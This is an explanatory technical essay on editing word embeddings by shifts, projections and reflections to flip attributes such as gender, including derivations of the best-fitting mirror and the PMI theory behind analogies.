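# Editing word embeddings by reflection, and whether one hyperplane can capture a binary attribute

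## What does it mean to edit a word's vector?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one vector. The vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that specifies a point in a space with that many dimensions. Software builds the table from a large body of text, and words that occur in similar contexts get nearby points. Editing a word's vector means applying a function to it, such as adding another vector, and then finding the word whose vector is nearest to the result.

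The edits discussed here flip a binary attribute, a property with two values such as male and female or singular and plural. An edit of gender should map *king* to its counterpart *queen*, the word that differs from it only in the value of the attribute, and map *queen* back to *king*. It should leave *person* unchanged, since *person* is an invariant word, one with no gender to flip. Whether one fixed map can do all of this depends on how the word vectors are arranged, which depends on how they are made.

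### Vectors from contexts

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with *ongchoi*, a borrowing from Cantonese. Someone who reads that ongchoi is sauteed with garlic, served over rice and eaten with salty sauces, and has seen spinach and chard described in similar ways, will guess that it is a leafy green. A computer can reach the same guess by counting nearby words. In Wikipedia, *cherry* occurs near *pie* 442 times and near *computer* twice, while *digital* occurs near *pie* 5 times and near *computer* 1,670 times. A row of such counts is a vector, but an unwieldy one, with an entry for each of perhaps 50,000 words and zeros in most of them.

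Word2vec, a pair of methods from Google, produces short vectors by prediction instead. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described both. The continuous bag-of-words model predicts a word from the words around it, and the skip-gram model predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Done literally, each skip-gram prediction means scoring the whole vocabulary, which may run to millions of words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with an easier exercise, negative sampling: tell a real neighbour from a handful of words drawn at random. For a word $w$, a true neighbour $c$ and random words $n_1, \dots, n_k$, training adjusts the vectors to raise

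$$\log \sigma(v'_c \cdot v_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-v'_{n_i} \cdot v_w),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each word has two vectors, $v$ for its appearances in the middle and $v'$ for its appearances as a neighbour. The first term pulls $v_w$ towards the neighbour vectors of words that really do occur beside it, and the second pushes it away from the rest. Two words with the same sort of neighbours get pulled the same way.

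*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) fits vectors so that, up to a constant for each word, the inner product of word $i$ and context word $k$ equals the logarithm of how often $k$ occurs near $i$. It uses the logarithm to turn ratios of probabilities into subtractions, which is relevant to editing because these ratios show what distinguishes one word from another. For example, *solid* is 8.9 times as probable near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* is about a twelfth as probable, while *water* and *fashion*, which do not discriminate between the two, have ratios close to 1. The difference vector, *ice* minus *steam*, is therefore meant to hold what separates the two words, with the rest cancelled out.

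Both methods assign one vector to each spelling. Ishibashi (2023) notes in *Semantic Operations on an Embedding Space* that the *bank* that takes deposits and the *bank* of a river share a vector. Language models instead compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word.

### Reading a vector back as a word

The usual measure of how alike two word vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

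$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. Many researchers scale every vector to length 1 beforehand, which makes the cosine equal to the inner product.

An edited vector will almost never match any word's vector exactly, because a few hundred thousand words are spread very thinly over a space of 300 dimensions. The standard remedy is to compute the edited vector's cosine with every word in the vocabulary and return the word with the highest value. This always gives an answer, which is convenient but can be misleading. The method returns a word even when the edited vector is far from all of them, and it returns the original word when the vector has moved only slightly.

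The best-known edit is *king* − *man* + *woman*. Mikolov and colleagues reported that *queen* is the word nearest to the result. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) paraphrases this as subtracting "manness" from *king*, which leaves some general royalty, and then adding "womanness". If the result were exactly *queen*, the two pairs would have the same difference vector, *king* − *queen* = *man* − *woman*, but real pairs satisfy this only roughly.

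The usual demonstration excludes the input words from the search, so *king* cannot be returned even when it is the nearest word, as it usually is. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed the input words as answers on a standard set of analogy problems and found that the nearest word to the result was the starting word (*king*, in this example) in 93% of cases. When Nissim and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Google's own vectors, accuracy fell from 74% to 21% with the input words allowed. Allowing them also changed the notorious completion of "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" from *homemaker* to *computer programmer*.

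Banning the input words as answers is defensible in an analogy quiz, because the expected answer is nearly always a fourth word. The ban doesn't suit editing, because the right result for an invariant word such as *person* is the word itself, and the ban forces a different one. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that "man is to apple as woman is to…" yields *apples*, simply because that is the closest word left once *apple* is excluded. The same thing happened for 76% of the plural pairs tested there. Testing an edit that is supposed to leave words alone therefore requires searching the whole vocabulary, including the starting word.

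### Which way to push

Even if the difference vectors were perfectly regular, adding one to a word's vector would still not be a complete method for editing it, as a made-up two-dimensional example shows. *Man* is at (2, 1), *woman* at (−2, 1), *king* at (2, 4) and *queen* at (−2, 4). The first coordinate represents gender and the second represents rank. The difference vector *man* − *woman* is (4, 0).

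Subtracting the difference vector from *king* gives (−2, 4), which is exactly *queen*. Subtracting it from *queen* gives (−6, 4), which is further out on the female side. No word lies at that point, and the nearest by cosine is *woman*. Getting from *queen* to *king* requires adding the difference vector instead. For *person*, at (0, 1), subtracting the vector gives *woman* and adding it gives *man*, though *person* should become neither.

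Whoever does this arithmetic therefore has to know already that *king* is male. *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer* (Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues, 2020) makes this dependence explicit. As the paper describes it, this method subtracts the difference vector from words on a list of male words, adds it to words on a list of female words, and skips all others. The paper objects that such lists take a lot of work to draw up for many words and many attributes. Sorting the vocabulary into male, female and neither is arguably also a good part of the job the method was meant to do.

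Their alternative is a task they call word attribute transfer. The aim is a single map $f$ for each attribute such that, for every pair of counterparts $m$ and $w$ and every invariant word $u$,

$$f(v_m) = v_w, \qquad f(v_w) = v_m, \qquad f(v_u) = v_u.$$

The user says which attribute to flip, and nothing more. The map gets no label for *king* as male or for *person* as neither, so the position of the point has to settle which way it moves, and whether it moves. Examples of pairs and of invariant words are available while fitting the map; the test uses words held back from the fitting. Besides gender, Ishibashi and colleagues tried singular and plural, capital and country, and antonyms. (Capital and country, *Tokyo* and *Japan*, are hardly two values of one property in the everyday sense, but the pairs fit the same mould.)

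Two scores measure success, both using the nearest-word lookup over the full vocabulary. Accuracy is the share of attribute words whose edited vector lies nearest to the correct counterpart. Stability is the share of invariant words whose edited vector still lies nearest to the word itself. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of test words with the attribute, each with its target $t$, and $\mathcal{N}$ the set of test words without it, then

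$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{(x,t) \in \mathcal{A}} \delta(f(v_x), t), \qquad \text{stability} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{N}} \delta(f(v_x), x),$$

where $\delta(v, t)$ is 1 if $t$ is the word nearest to $v$ by cosine and 0 otherwise. There is no credit for a near miss: if *man* comes out as *girl*, that is an error. Antonyms need a looser rule, since a word can have several good opposites, and in his later thesis Ishibashi counts any of the listed ones as correct.

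Accuracy and stability are informative only when read together, since a map that does nothing scores 100% on stability and 0% on accuracy. High stability shows only that invariant vectors did not move far enough to become some other word, so a map that moves every vector slightly can score as well as one that leaves invariant vectors unchanged. A shift that always subtracts the male-female difference can get male words right but will miss female ones, which limits its accuracy to about half on a test with equal numbers of each.

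### Why anyone wants such edits

The most practical use is rewriting text to get more training data. Applying a gender edit to each word of "He is a boy" should produce "She is a girl". Two of those four words have no gender, and the proportion is much higher in longer sentences, so a map with poor stability would ruin the sentence even if it changed the gendered words accurately. The same method can also produce deliberately incorrect sentences. Takahashi, Ishibashi and colleagues, in *単語属性変換で作成した疑似負例データを用いた自動機械翻訳評価*, flipped word attributes in a corpus of translations to create false examples, then used them as extra training data for a program that grades machine translation. After this training, the program's grades agreed more closely with human grades.

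Other edits remove an attribute, whereas attribute transfer exchanges one value for another. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) addresses the worry that the vectors of gender-neutral words, such as *shoes* and *flight attendant*, carry gender associations. Both kinds of edit need to leave the rest of a word's meaning intact, and looking at its nearest words is again a handy check. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) lists the closest neighbours of some randomly chosen words before and after erasing gender. The neighbours of *clean* are *keep*, *wash* and *cleaning* both times, while *spiritual* loses *faith* and gains *emotional*.

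The remaining reason to edit vectors is to learn how the embedding represents an attribute. If a simple map fitted to a few dozen word pairs also works on other pairs, that is evidence that the embedding stores the attribute in a regular way, and the form of the map suggests what the regularity is. A dictionary of pairs could also swap *king* and *queen*, but it would not provide this evidence.

### Sides of a hyperplane

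One candidate for the regularity is that a vertical line through zero on the flat map above separates the words by gender, with *man* and *king* to its right, *woman* and *queen* to its left, and *person* on the line. The general name for a flat dividing surface like this is a hyperplane. It is a line in a plane, a flat sheet in a room, and a flat 299-dimensional surface in a 300-dimensional space.

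A hyperplane is determined by a normal vector $a$, which is perpendicular to it, and any point $c$ on it. The sign of $(v - c) \cdot a$ shows which side a point $v$ is on. With $a = (1, 0)$ and $c = (0, 0)$, the value is 2 for *king*, −2 for *queen* and 0 for *person*. Reversing $a$ swaps the signs but doesn't move the line, so which side counts as positive is a matter of convention. But moving $c$ to (3, 0) moves the line, and all five words then fall on the same side.

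A word's position relative to such a line is the kind of information that the sum lacked. *King* moves left because it is on the right, so no list is needed. Reflecting across the line swaps *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*, and leaves *person* where it is because it lies on the line.

But being on opposite sides of the line is not enough for reflection to turn *king* into *queen*. If *queen* were at (−6, 1), the line would still separate every male word from every female one. The mirror image of *king* would still fall at (−2, 4), but the nearest word to that point would now be *person*.

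## What do shifts, projections and reflections assume about word pairs?

For a reflection to map one word in a pair to the other, the words must do more than lie on opposite sides of the hyperplane. Shifts and projections have their own requirements. We can derive all of these from the formulas, without examining a real embedding.

From here on, $x$ is the vector of a word and $t$ is the vector of its counterpart. A shift adds one fixed vector $b$ to every point:

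$$\text{Shift}(v) = v + b.$$

The other two maps depend on where the point is. Take the hyperplane through $c$ with normal vector $a$, and let $u = a/\|a\|$ be the normal scaled to length 1. The number $s(v) = (v - c)\cdot u$ is the distance from $v$ to the hyperplane, positive on one side and negative on the other. Then

$$\text{Proj}(v) = v - s(v)\,u, \qquad \text{Ref}(v) = v - 2\,s(v)\,u = v - 2\,\frac{(v-c)\cdot a}{a \cdot a}\,a.$$

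A projection moves the point straight onto the hyperplane. A reflection moves it twice as far, to the same distance on the other side.

*HousE* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) puts projection and reflection into one family of maps, $v - \tau\, s(v)\,u$, for hyperplanes through the origin. Setting $\tau = 0$ leaves every point in place, $\tau = 1$ gives the projection and $\tau = 2$ gives the reflection. Each map multiplies the signed distance $s(v)$ by $1 - \tau$ and changes nothing else about the point. The map is invertible for every $\tau$ except 1, where the distance always becomes 0. Points from opposite sides can then land on the same spot, and no later step can separate them. Projection is therefore useful for removing gender from a vector but not for turning *king* into *queen*.

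All three are affine maps, of the form $v \mapsto Av + b$ for some matrix $A$ and vector $b$. The matrix $A$ is $I$ for a shift, $I - uu^\top$ for a projection and $I - 2uu^\top$ for a reflection, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and $u^\top$ is $u$ written as a row.

### Why a shift needs a sign

Suppose one shift takes a word to its counterpart and also takes the counterpart back. Then

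$$t = x + b \quad \text{and} \quad x = t + b, \quad \text{so} \quad x = x + 2b \quad \text{and} \quad b = 0.$$

A shift can exchange two words only if they already have the same vector, in which case the shift is zero.

This problem is well known in research on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "A is married to B". The TransE method learns a vector for each person or thing and a shift for each relation. Marriage holds in both directions, and *Knowledge Graph Embedding Bi-Vector Models for Symmetric Relation* (2019) gives the proof above for the spouse relation. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) point out in *RotatE* that as the shift shrinks to zero, training also pushes the vectors of related people or things towards each other.

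Ishibashi tried a version of TransE on word pairs, first applying learned matrices to the word vectors. For male and female words in word2vec, the correct counterpart was never the nearest word but was among the nearest three 75% of the time, and stability was 100%. A shift close to zero would produce this pattern, because each word would stay nearest to itself with its counterpart close by.

Ordinary editing doesn't retrain the vectors, so they can't move together, and the problem appears when fitting the shift. The least-squares shift for a list of pairs is the average of their difference vectors. If the list contains every pair in both directions, each difference $t - x$ cancels its opposite $x - t$, so the average is zero and the best shift leaves every vector unchanged.

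*Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) avoids the problem by defining a word relationship as an invertible map $f$ on ordered pairs, with $f(x) = t$ and $f^{-1}(t) = x$. A shift by $b$ fits this definition because its inverse is the shift by $-b$. But someone still has to decide whether to apply $f$ or $f^{-1}$ to each word, which again requires a list of male and female words.

### Maps that undo themselves

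Let $f$ be a map that meets the three conditions of attribute transfer, and let $p$ be an invariant word. Applying $f$ twice gives

$$f(f(x)) = f(t) = x, \qquad f(f(t)) = f(x) = t, \qquad f(f(p)) = f(p) = p.$$

So $f$ is an involution on these words, meaning that applying it twice returns each word to its starting point. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the ideal map is an involution on the whole space. This goes slightly further than the argument supports, because the three conditions constrain the map only at the points where words are.

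A reflection is an involution everywhere. Because $u \cdot u = 1$, the reflected point has $s(\text{Ref}(v)) = s(v) - 2s(v) = -s(v)$, and so

$$\text{Ref}(\text{Ref}(v)) = v - 2s(v)\,u + 2s(v)\,u = v.$$

Applying a map from Li and colleagues' family twice multiplies a vector's distance to the hyperplane by $(1-\tau)^2$. This factor equals 1 only when $\tau$ is 0, which leaves every vector unchanged, or 2, which gives the reflection. The reflection is therefore the only map in the family that moves vectors and returns them to their original positions when applied again.

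Not every involution is useful. The map $v \mapsto -v$ is one, but it sends *person* to the opposite side of the space along with everything else. Other involutions reverse only some directions. RotatE replaces shifts with rotations in a set of planes, and Sun and colleagues show that a relation that holds both ways must leave each plane alone or give it half a turn, which reverses two directions at once. A reflection reverses only one direction, so in a 300-dimensional space it leaves every point on a 299-dimensional hyperplane fixed.

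Unless an affine map is the identity, which changes nothing, all the points it fixes lie on one hyperplane. In a 300-dimensional space, for example, a map that fixes 301 points that don't all lie on one hyperplane fixes every point. An embedding has many thousands of words without gender, and an affine edit can keep all of them exactly in place and still move other words only if the genderless words share a hyperplane.

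Ishibashi and colleagues assume that invariant words lie on the mirror. Any affine edit would need the same assumption or a stronger one. The assumption is tolerable because small movements don't change the result of the nearest-word lookup.

### What an exact mirror requires

Suppose a mirror does send $x$ to $t$. Then the difference vector and the midpoint are

$$t - x = -2s(x)\,u, \qquad \frac{x+t}{2} = x - s(x)\,u = \text{Proj}(x).$$

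If reflection exchanges $x$ and $t$, their difference vector is parallel to the mirror's normal and their midpoint lies on the mirror. Conversely, if both conditions hold, the mirror cuts the segment from $x$ to $t$ in half at a right angle, so reflection exchanges the two points. For one mirror to work for a whole attribute, every pair's difference vector must be parallel to its normal, and every pair's midpoint and every invariant word must lie on it.

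A shift is exact only if every difference vector, subtracted in the same order, equals $b$, so the differences must agree in both length and direction. The midpoints can be anywhere. A nonzero shift moves every point, so it cannot leave invariant words unchanged. A projection merges the two members of a pair whenever their difference is parallel to the normal, regardless of the length of the difference or the location of the midpoint.

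All three maps therefore require the differences between paired words to be parallel. A shift also requires these differences to have equal lengths, and a reflection requires each pair's midpoint to lie on the mirror. Two small examples show that neither extra condition implies the other.

In a two-dimensional example, *man* is at (−1, 0) and *woman* at (1, 0), *king* at (−1, 2) and *queen* at (1, 2), and *actor* at (0, 1) and *actress* at (2, 1). The last pair is further to the right because many people use *actor* for both sexes, a case that Ishibashi and colleagues raise against using a single mirror. Every difference vector is (2, 0), so a shift of (2, 0) moves each male word exactly onto its partner. The midpoints are (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and no vertical line passes through all three. A vertical mirror at 0 swaps the words in the first two pairs, but it leaves *actor* in place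 and moves *actress* to (−2, 1), where there is no word.

For the pairs (−1, 0)/(1, 0) and (−3, 2)/(3, 2), reflection across the vertical line x = 0 maps each word exactly to its partner. The differences within the pairs are (2, 0) and (6, 0), so the mean shift is (4, 0). This shift sends (−1, 0) to (3, 0) and (−3, 2) to (1, 2), missing each target by 2.

A reflection is no more flexible than a shift, even though it allows the differences between paired words to vary in length. In 300 dimensions, both have 300 free parameters. A shift has one for each dimension, while a reflection has 299 for the direction of the hyperplane's normal and one for its position. The first pair fixes all of them, and each further pair must satisfy 300 equations in either case. A shift requires every difference to have the same length, whereas a reflection requires every pair's midpoint to lie on the hyperplane.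 The other 299 equations constrain the direction of the difference in both cases.

There is one common situation in which the midpoint condition comes free. If both vectors in a pair have the same length, then

$$(t - x)\cdot(t + x) = \|t\|^2 - \|x\|^2 = 0,$$

so the midpoint is at right angles to the difference. Researchers who scale every vector to length 1 thus get midpoints on a mirror through the origin automatically, provided the differences are exactly parallel. With such vectors, any set of pairs that a shift fits exactly is also a set that a mirror fits exactly. For real pairs the condition on direction is the difficult one, and how nearly parallel their differences are is a matter of measurement.

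### A test that needs no mirror

Reflections preserve distances. If $v$ and $w$ are any two points, then

$$\text{Ref}(v) - \text{Ref}(w) = (v - w) - 2\big((v-w)\cdot u\big)u,$$

which is the old difference with its component along $u$ reversed. Reversing a component doesn't change a vector's length. So if one mirror exchanges *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*, the distance from *king* to *man* must equal the distance from *queen* to *woman*. Anyone can check this without fitting anything. With vectors of length 1 it is enough to compare cosines, because the squared distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine.

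This comparison doesn't distinguish mirrors from shifts, since shifts preserve distances too. But a mirror also requires the distance from *king* to *woman* to equal the distance from *queen* to *man*, which a shift does not. In the example with *actor*, the distances from *man* to *actor* and from *woman* to *actress* are both 1.41, as a mirror requires. But *man* is 3.16 from *actress* and *woman* is 1.41 from *actor*, so no mirror can exchange both pairs.

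Invariant words can be tested too, because a point on the mirror is equally far from both members of every pair the mirror exchanges. For example, *person* must be as close to *king* as to *queen*. The complaint that the vector of *flight attendant* carries a gender association means, in these terms, that the word lies off the mirror.

Failing the test rules out an exact mirror, but some sets of pairs pass without having one. For example, the three-dimensional pairs (−1, 0, 0)/(1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 5)/(0, 1, 5) pass both the straight and the crossed comparison. A half-turn about the third axis swaps the two points within each pair, but no single mirror can do this for both pairs because their differences point in different directions.

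### The best mirror for imperfect pairs

Real pairs will not meet these conditions exactly, so the practical question is which mirror comes closest. Elementary algebra answers it. Let $d = t - x$ be the difference vector of a pair and $m = (x+t)/2$ its midpoint. Putting $x = m - d/2$ into the formula for the reflection gives the miss:

$$\text{Ref}(x) - t = -\big(d - (u\cdot d)\,u\big) - 2\big(u\cdot(m-c)\big)u.$$

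The part in the first bracket is the part of the difference that runs along the mirror, which a reflection can't correct. The other part is twice the distance from the midpoint to the mirror. The two are at right angles, so their squares add up. Summed over all pairs, the squared error is

$$E = \sum \|d\|^2 - \sum (u\cdot d)^2 + 4\sum \big(u\cdot(m-c)\big)^2.$$

Reflections preserve distances, so reflecting $t$ and comparing the result with $x$ gives the same error as reflecting $x$ and comparing the result with $t$. It therefore doesn't matter which member of a pair comes first.

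The position of the mirror appears only in the last sum, which is smallest when the mirror passes through the mean midpoint $\bar m$. Jacobson (2020), in *Least-Squares Affine Reflection Using Eigen Decomposition*, reaches the same result by calculus: the average of all the points lies on the best mirror. With $c = \bar m$, the error becomes

$$E = \sum \|d\|^2 - u^\top S u, \qquad S = \sum d d^\top - 4\sum (m - \bar m)(m-\bar m)^\top.$$

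It remains to make $u^\top S u$ as large as possible. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For a symmetric matrix such as $S$, the largest value of $u^\top S u$ over vectors of length 1 is the largest eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector attains it. So the best normal is the top eigenvector of $S$, and the error is $\sum\|d\|^2$ minus the top eigenvalue. (Jacobson takes the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix equal to $-S/4$, which gives the same direction.)

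Leaving every word where it was costs $\sum\|d\|^2$. If no eigenvalue of $S$ is positive, no mirror does better than this. Written out for a single direction $u$, a mirror helps only if

$$\sum \left(\frac{u \cdot d}{2}\right)^2 > \sum \big(u\cdot(m - \bar m)\big)^2.$$

A reflection brings words closer to their partners only if, along the normal, the root-mean-square distance from words to their own pair's midpoint is greater than that from the midpoints to the mean midpoint. If pairs such as *king* and *queen* are only slightly apart in some direction but their midpoints are widely scattered along it, reflecting along that direction leaves words further from their partners, on a root-mean-square average, than not reflecting them.

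For the three pairs with *actor*, the mean midpoint is (1/3, 1) and

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 8/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 28/3 & 0 \\ 0 & -8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top eigenvalue is 28/3 and its eigenvector is (1, 0), so the best mirror is the vertical line at 1/3. This mirror's squared error is 12 − 28/3 = 8/3, compared with 12 for leaving the vectors unchanged and 4 for the mirror at 0.

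However, the smallest squared error doesn't always give the highest accuracy. With the mirror at 0, the cosine lookup returns the correct counterpart for four of the six words and fails on *actor* and *actress*. One pair's displaced midpoint shifts the least-squares mirror to 1/3, away from the position that reflected the other pairs exactly. The lookup still fails on both words, returning *queen* for *actor* and *king* for *actress*. It now fails on *queen* too, which used to land exactly on *king* but now lands at (−1/3, 2), where the nearest word by cosine is *actor*, so only three of the six are correct.

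An invariant word $p$ enters the same calculation as a pair whose difference is zero and whose midpoint is $p$. A reflection moves it by $2s(p)$, which adds $4(u\cdot(p - c))^2$ to the error. Ishibashi and colleagues train a small neural network to output $a$ and $c$, minimising a loss that consists only of the squared errors for pairs and for invariant words, averaged separately. For a single mirror and a single attribute, the eigenvector calculation gives the minimum directly, once each term is properly weighted.

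Palaeontologists face the same problem with fossil skulls that rock has crushed out of shape. In *Symmetry Restoration by Stretching*, Kazhdan, Amenta and colleagues (2009) use pairs of points that an expert has marked on a skull and that used to be mirror images. They derive the same error in three dimensions and prove that exactly symmetric pairs give a matrix with exactly one eigenvalue of the useful sign, which is positive for $S$.

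That would be a useful check on word pairs, but word pairs are usually scarce. Ishibashi and colleagues had 29 male-female pairs for training, in a space of 300 dimensions. Making a mirror pass through all 29 midpoints puts only 28 conditions on its normal, which leaves a 272-dimensional space of normals to choose from. Unless the vectors line up in a special way, $S$ also has 29 positive eigenvalues. A mirror will therefore always fit the training pairs better than leaving the vectors unchanged, even if the pairs are nonsense, and only pairs held back from the fitting can show whether it has captured a real pattern. The midpoint condition, which looks hard to meet for *actor* and *actress* in the plane, is easy to meet for a few dozen pairs in 300 dimensions, but it is hard to meet for a new pair with the same mirror.

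### One edit after another

Reflecting across a mirror at position $p$ along the normal $u$ turns a coordinate $\alpha$ into $2p - \alpha$. Reflecting again across a parallel mirror at position $q$ turns that into $2q - 2p + \alpha$. Together, the two reflections are a shift by $2(q - p)u$, twice the gap between the mirrors. In the example, reflecting across the vertical line at 0 and then the one at 1 gives the shift of (2, 0) that worked for every male word. Reversing the order of the mirrors reverses the sign of the shift, giving (−2, 0), which works for every female word.

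To handle pairs like *actor* and *actress*, Ishibashi and colleagues propose a word-dependent mirror, which a neural network computes from each input vector. Any two different points have exactly one mirror that exchanges them, so such mirrors can in principle send any word to any other. As they acknowledge, the resulting map is no longer guaranteed to be an involution. Suppose the network gives *actor* a vertical mirror at x = 1 and *actress* one at x = 0.8. Then *actor* goes from (0, 1) to (2, 1), the position of *actress*, but reflecting *actress* gives (−0.4, 1), which misses the starting point by 0.4, twice the distance between the mirrors.

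Flipping the gender and number of *king* should give *queens* in either order. With shifts, the order never matters, because vectors can be added in any order. With reflections across two different mirrors, the order doesn't matter only if the normals are orthogonal, in which case each reflection changes a coordinate that the other leaves alone. Otherwise, the two reflections combine into a rotation by twice the angle between the mirrors, and swapping their order reverses the rotation. If the mirrors are at 80° to each other, the two orders rotate by 160° in opposite directions, so the results end up 40° apart within the plane of the two normals. Editing several attributes with one mirror each therefore also assumes that the attributes have orthogonal normals.

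### Freer maps

If a single mirror is too rigid, we can allow more general maps. Li and colleagues prove that every rotation of a $k$-dimensional space is a chain of $k$ reflections if $k$ is even and $k - 1$ if $k$ is odd. Rotations and reflections together make up the orthogonal maps, the linear maps that preserve distances. In 300 dimensions, an orthogonal map has 44,850 free parameters, compared with 300 for a mirror. It can reverse many directions at once, as the half turn did, so the differences no longer have to be parallel, but it must still pass the distance test.

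A general affine map has 90,300 parameters and doesn't have to satisfy even that condition. Oblique reflections are affine maps that are still involutions, but they move points across the mirror along a fixed direction other than the normal. For example, the map that sends $(\alpha, \beta)$ to $(2\beta - \alpha, \beta)$ exchanges *man* with *woman* and *actor* with *actress* exactly. Its mirror is the diagonal line through the two pairs' midpoints, and points cross it horizontally. The map doesn't exchange *king* and *queen*, because their midpoint is off the diagonal.

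An oblique reflection is an ordinary reflection in a stretched space. Kazhdan and colleagues use this to restore the symmetry of deformed skulls. They rescale the points so that they spread equally in all directions, which makes the pairs symmetric if any linear map could have done so. A failed distance test may therefore be due more to the scaling of the coordinates than to any lack of symmetry in the pairs.

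An affine map is flexible enough to overfit, which means matching the training examples without learning anything that applies to others. In a 300-dimensional space, it can send 301 points in general position to any targets. It could therefore exchange the members of 150 training pairs perfectly, even if someone had paired the words at random. Requiring the map to be an involution wouldn't prevent this, since some affine involution also exchanges them. Ishibashi and colleagues trained on 29 pairs for gender, 59 for capitals and 90 for plurals, all well below 150.

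For each category of word pairs, Ethayarajh averaged the difference vectors, added the average to 2,000 randomly chosen word vectors, and found the orthogonal map and the general linear map that came closest to reproducing the result. Both maps therefore imitate a shift, and the experiment doesn't show whether word pairs are mirror images. Over 14 categories, the shift was right 78.2% of the time, the orthogonal map 76.1% and the linear map 79.8%. Each was tested in one direction only, on the same pairs that had supplied the average. The orthogonal map was better than the shift for opposites (62.1% against 51.7%) and much worse for cities and their states (52.9% against 92.6%). The linear map has 90,000 parameters and the shift has 300, but the linear map was less than two percentage points more accurate.

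## Do word pairs share one direction?

Neither word2vec nor GloVe receives a list of word pairs during training, so if difference vectors are parallel, that must come from the training text. Theory gives good reason to expect parallel differences. Measurements on real vectors show that pairs do share a direction, but it accounts for less than half of the typical difference.

### From counts to difference vectors

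The theory starts from pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For a word $w$ and a neighbour $c$,

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)},$$

where $P(w,c)$ is the probability that a pair of nearby words drawn from the text is $w$ and $c$, and $P(w)$ and $P(c)$ are the frequencies of the two words. PMI is 0 when the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they do so more often.

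Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that negative sampling pushes inner products towards PMI. Let $z = v_w \cdot v'_c$. Training treats $w$ and $c$ as true neighbours in proportion to $P(w,c)$, and as a random pair in proportion to $kP(w)P(c)$, because it draws $k$ random words for each true neighbour. The part of the objective that depends on $z$ is therefore

$$P(w,c)\log\sigma(z) + k\,P(w)P(c)\log\sigma(-z).$$

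At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives $P(w,c)\,\sigma(-z) = k\,P(w)P(c)\,\sigma(z)$. Since $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z) = e^z$,

$$v_w \cdot v'_c = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k.$$

If the vectors had enough dimensions to satisfy this for every pair of words, they would factorise the PMI table, meaning each entry minus a constant would be the inner product of one word vector and one neighbour vector.

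Subtracting the equation for *queen* from the one for *king* removes the constant and the frequency of $c$:

$$(v_{king} - v_{queen})\cdot v'_c = \log\frac{P(c \mid king)}{P(c \mid queen)}.$$

Suppose *his* is four times as probable near *king* as near *queen*, and also four times as probable near *man* as near *woman*. The difference vectors *king* − *queen* and *man* − *woman* then have the same inner product, log 4, with the neighbour vector of *his*. If the ratios match for every neighbour, and the neighbour vectors span the space, the two difference vectors must be equal.

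For the differences to be parallel but unequal in length, the logarithms of the ratios only have to be proportional. For example, *his* could be four times as probable near *king* and sixteen times as probable near *man*, provided that the same factor of two applies to the logarithms for every other neighbour. Reflection can handle differences of unequal length, but adding the same vector to every word can't.

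In real text, the ratios match only loosely. *King* often follows *Stephen*, and *queen* often comes before *Latifah*, for reasons unrelated to *man* and *woman*.

### Two proofs from 2019

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, which appeared at a conference in 2019, worked out what the counts must look like for a shift to be exact. They assume that the vectors reproduce PMI exactly, that each word's neighbour vector is its word vector times a constant $\lambda$, and that every word has the same probability $\rho$ of occurring near itself. Expanding the squared distance between two words then gives

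$$\lambda\,\|v_x - v_t\|^2 = 2\log\rho - \big[\text{PMI}(x,t) + \log P(x,t)\big].$$

They call the bracket the co-occurrence shifted PMI, and the larger it is, the closer together the two words are. For both pairs to share one shift, *king* must be as far from *queen* as *man* is from *woman*, and as far from *man* as *queen* is from *woman*, so the bracket must match in both comparisons. The theorem also requires the four vectors to lie in one plane, and it presents these conditions as sufficient.

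These conditions are necessary but not quite sufficient. For example, if (−2, 0) is paired with (−1, 1), and (1, 1) with (2, 0), both differences have length √2, both cross-distances are √10, and all four points lie in a plane, yet the differences are at right angles. This matters little in practice because the assumptions hold only roughly. On real word2vec vectors, Ethayarajh and colleagues found a correlation of just over 0.5 between the bracket and the negative squared distance.

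Allen and Hospedales, in *Analogies Explained* (2019), took a different route, through paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if they predict the same neighbours. For words $a$ and $b$, the rules of probability give

$$\text{PMI}(a,c) + \text{PMI}(b,c) = \log\frac{P(c\mid a,b)}{P(c)} + \log\frac{P(a\mid c)P(b\mid c)}{P(a,b\mid c)} - \log\frac{P(a)P(b)}{P(a,b)}.$$

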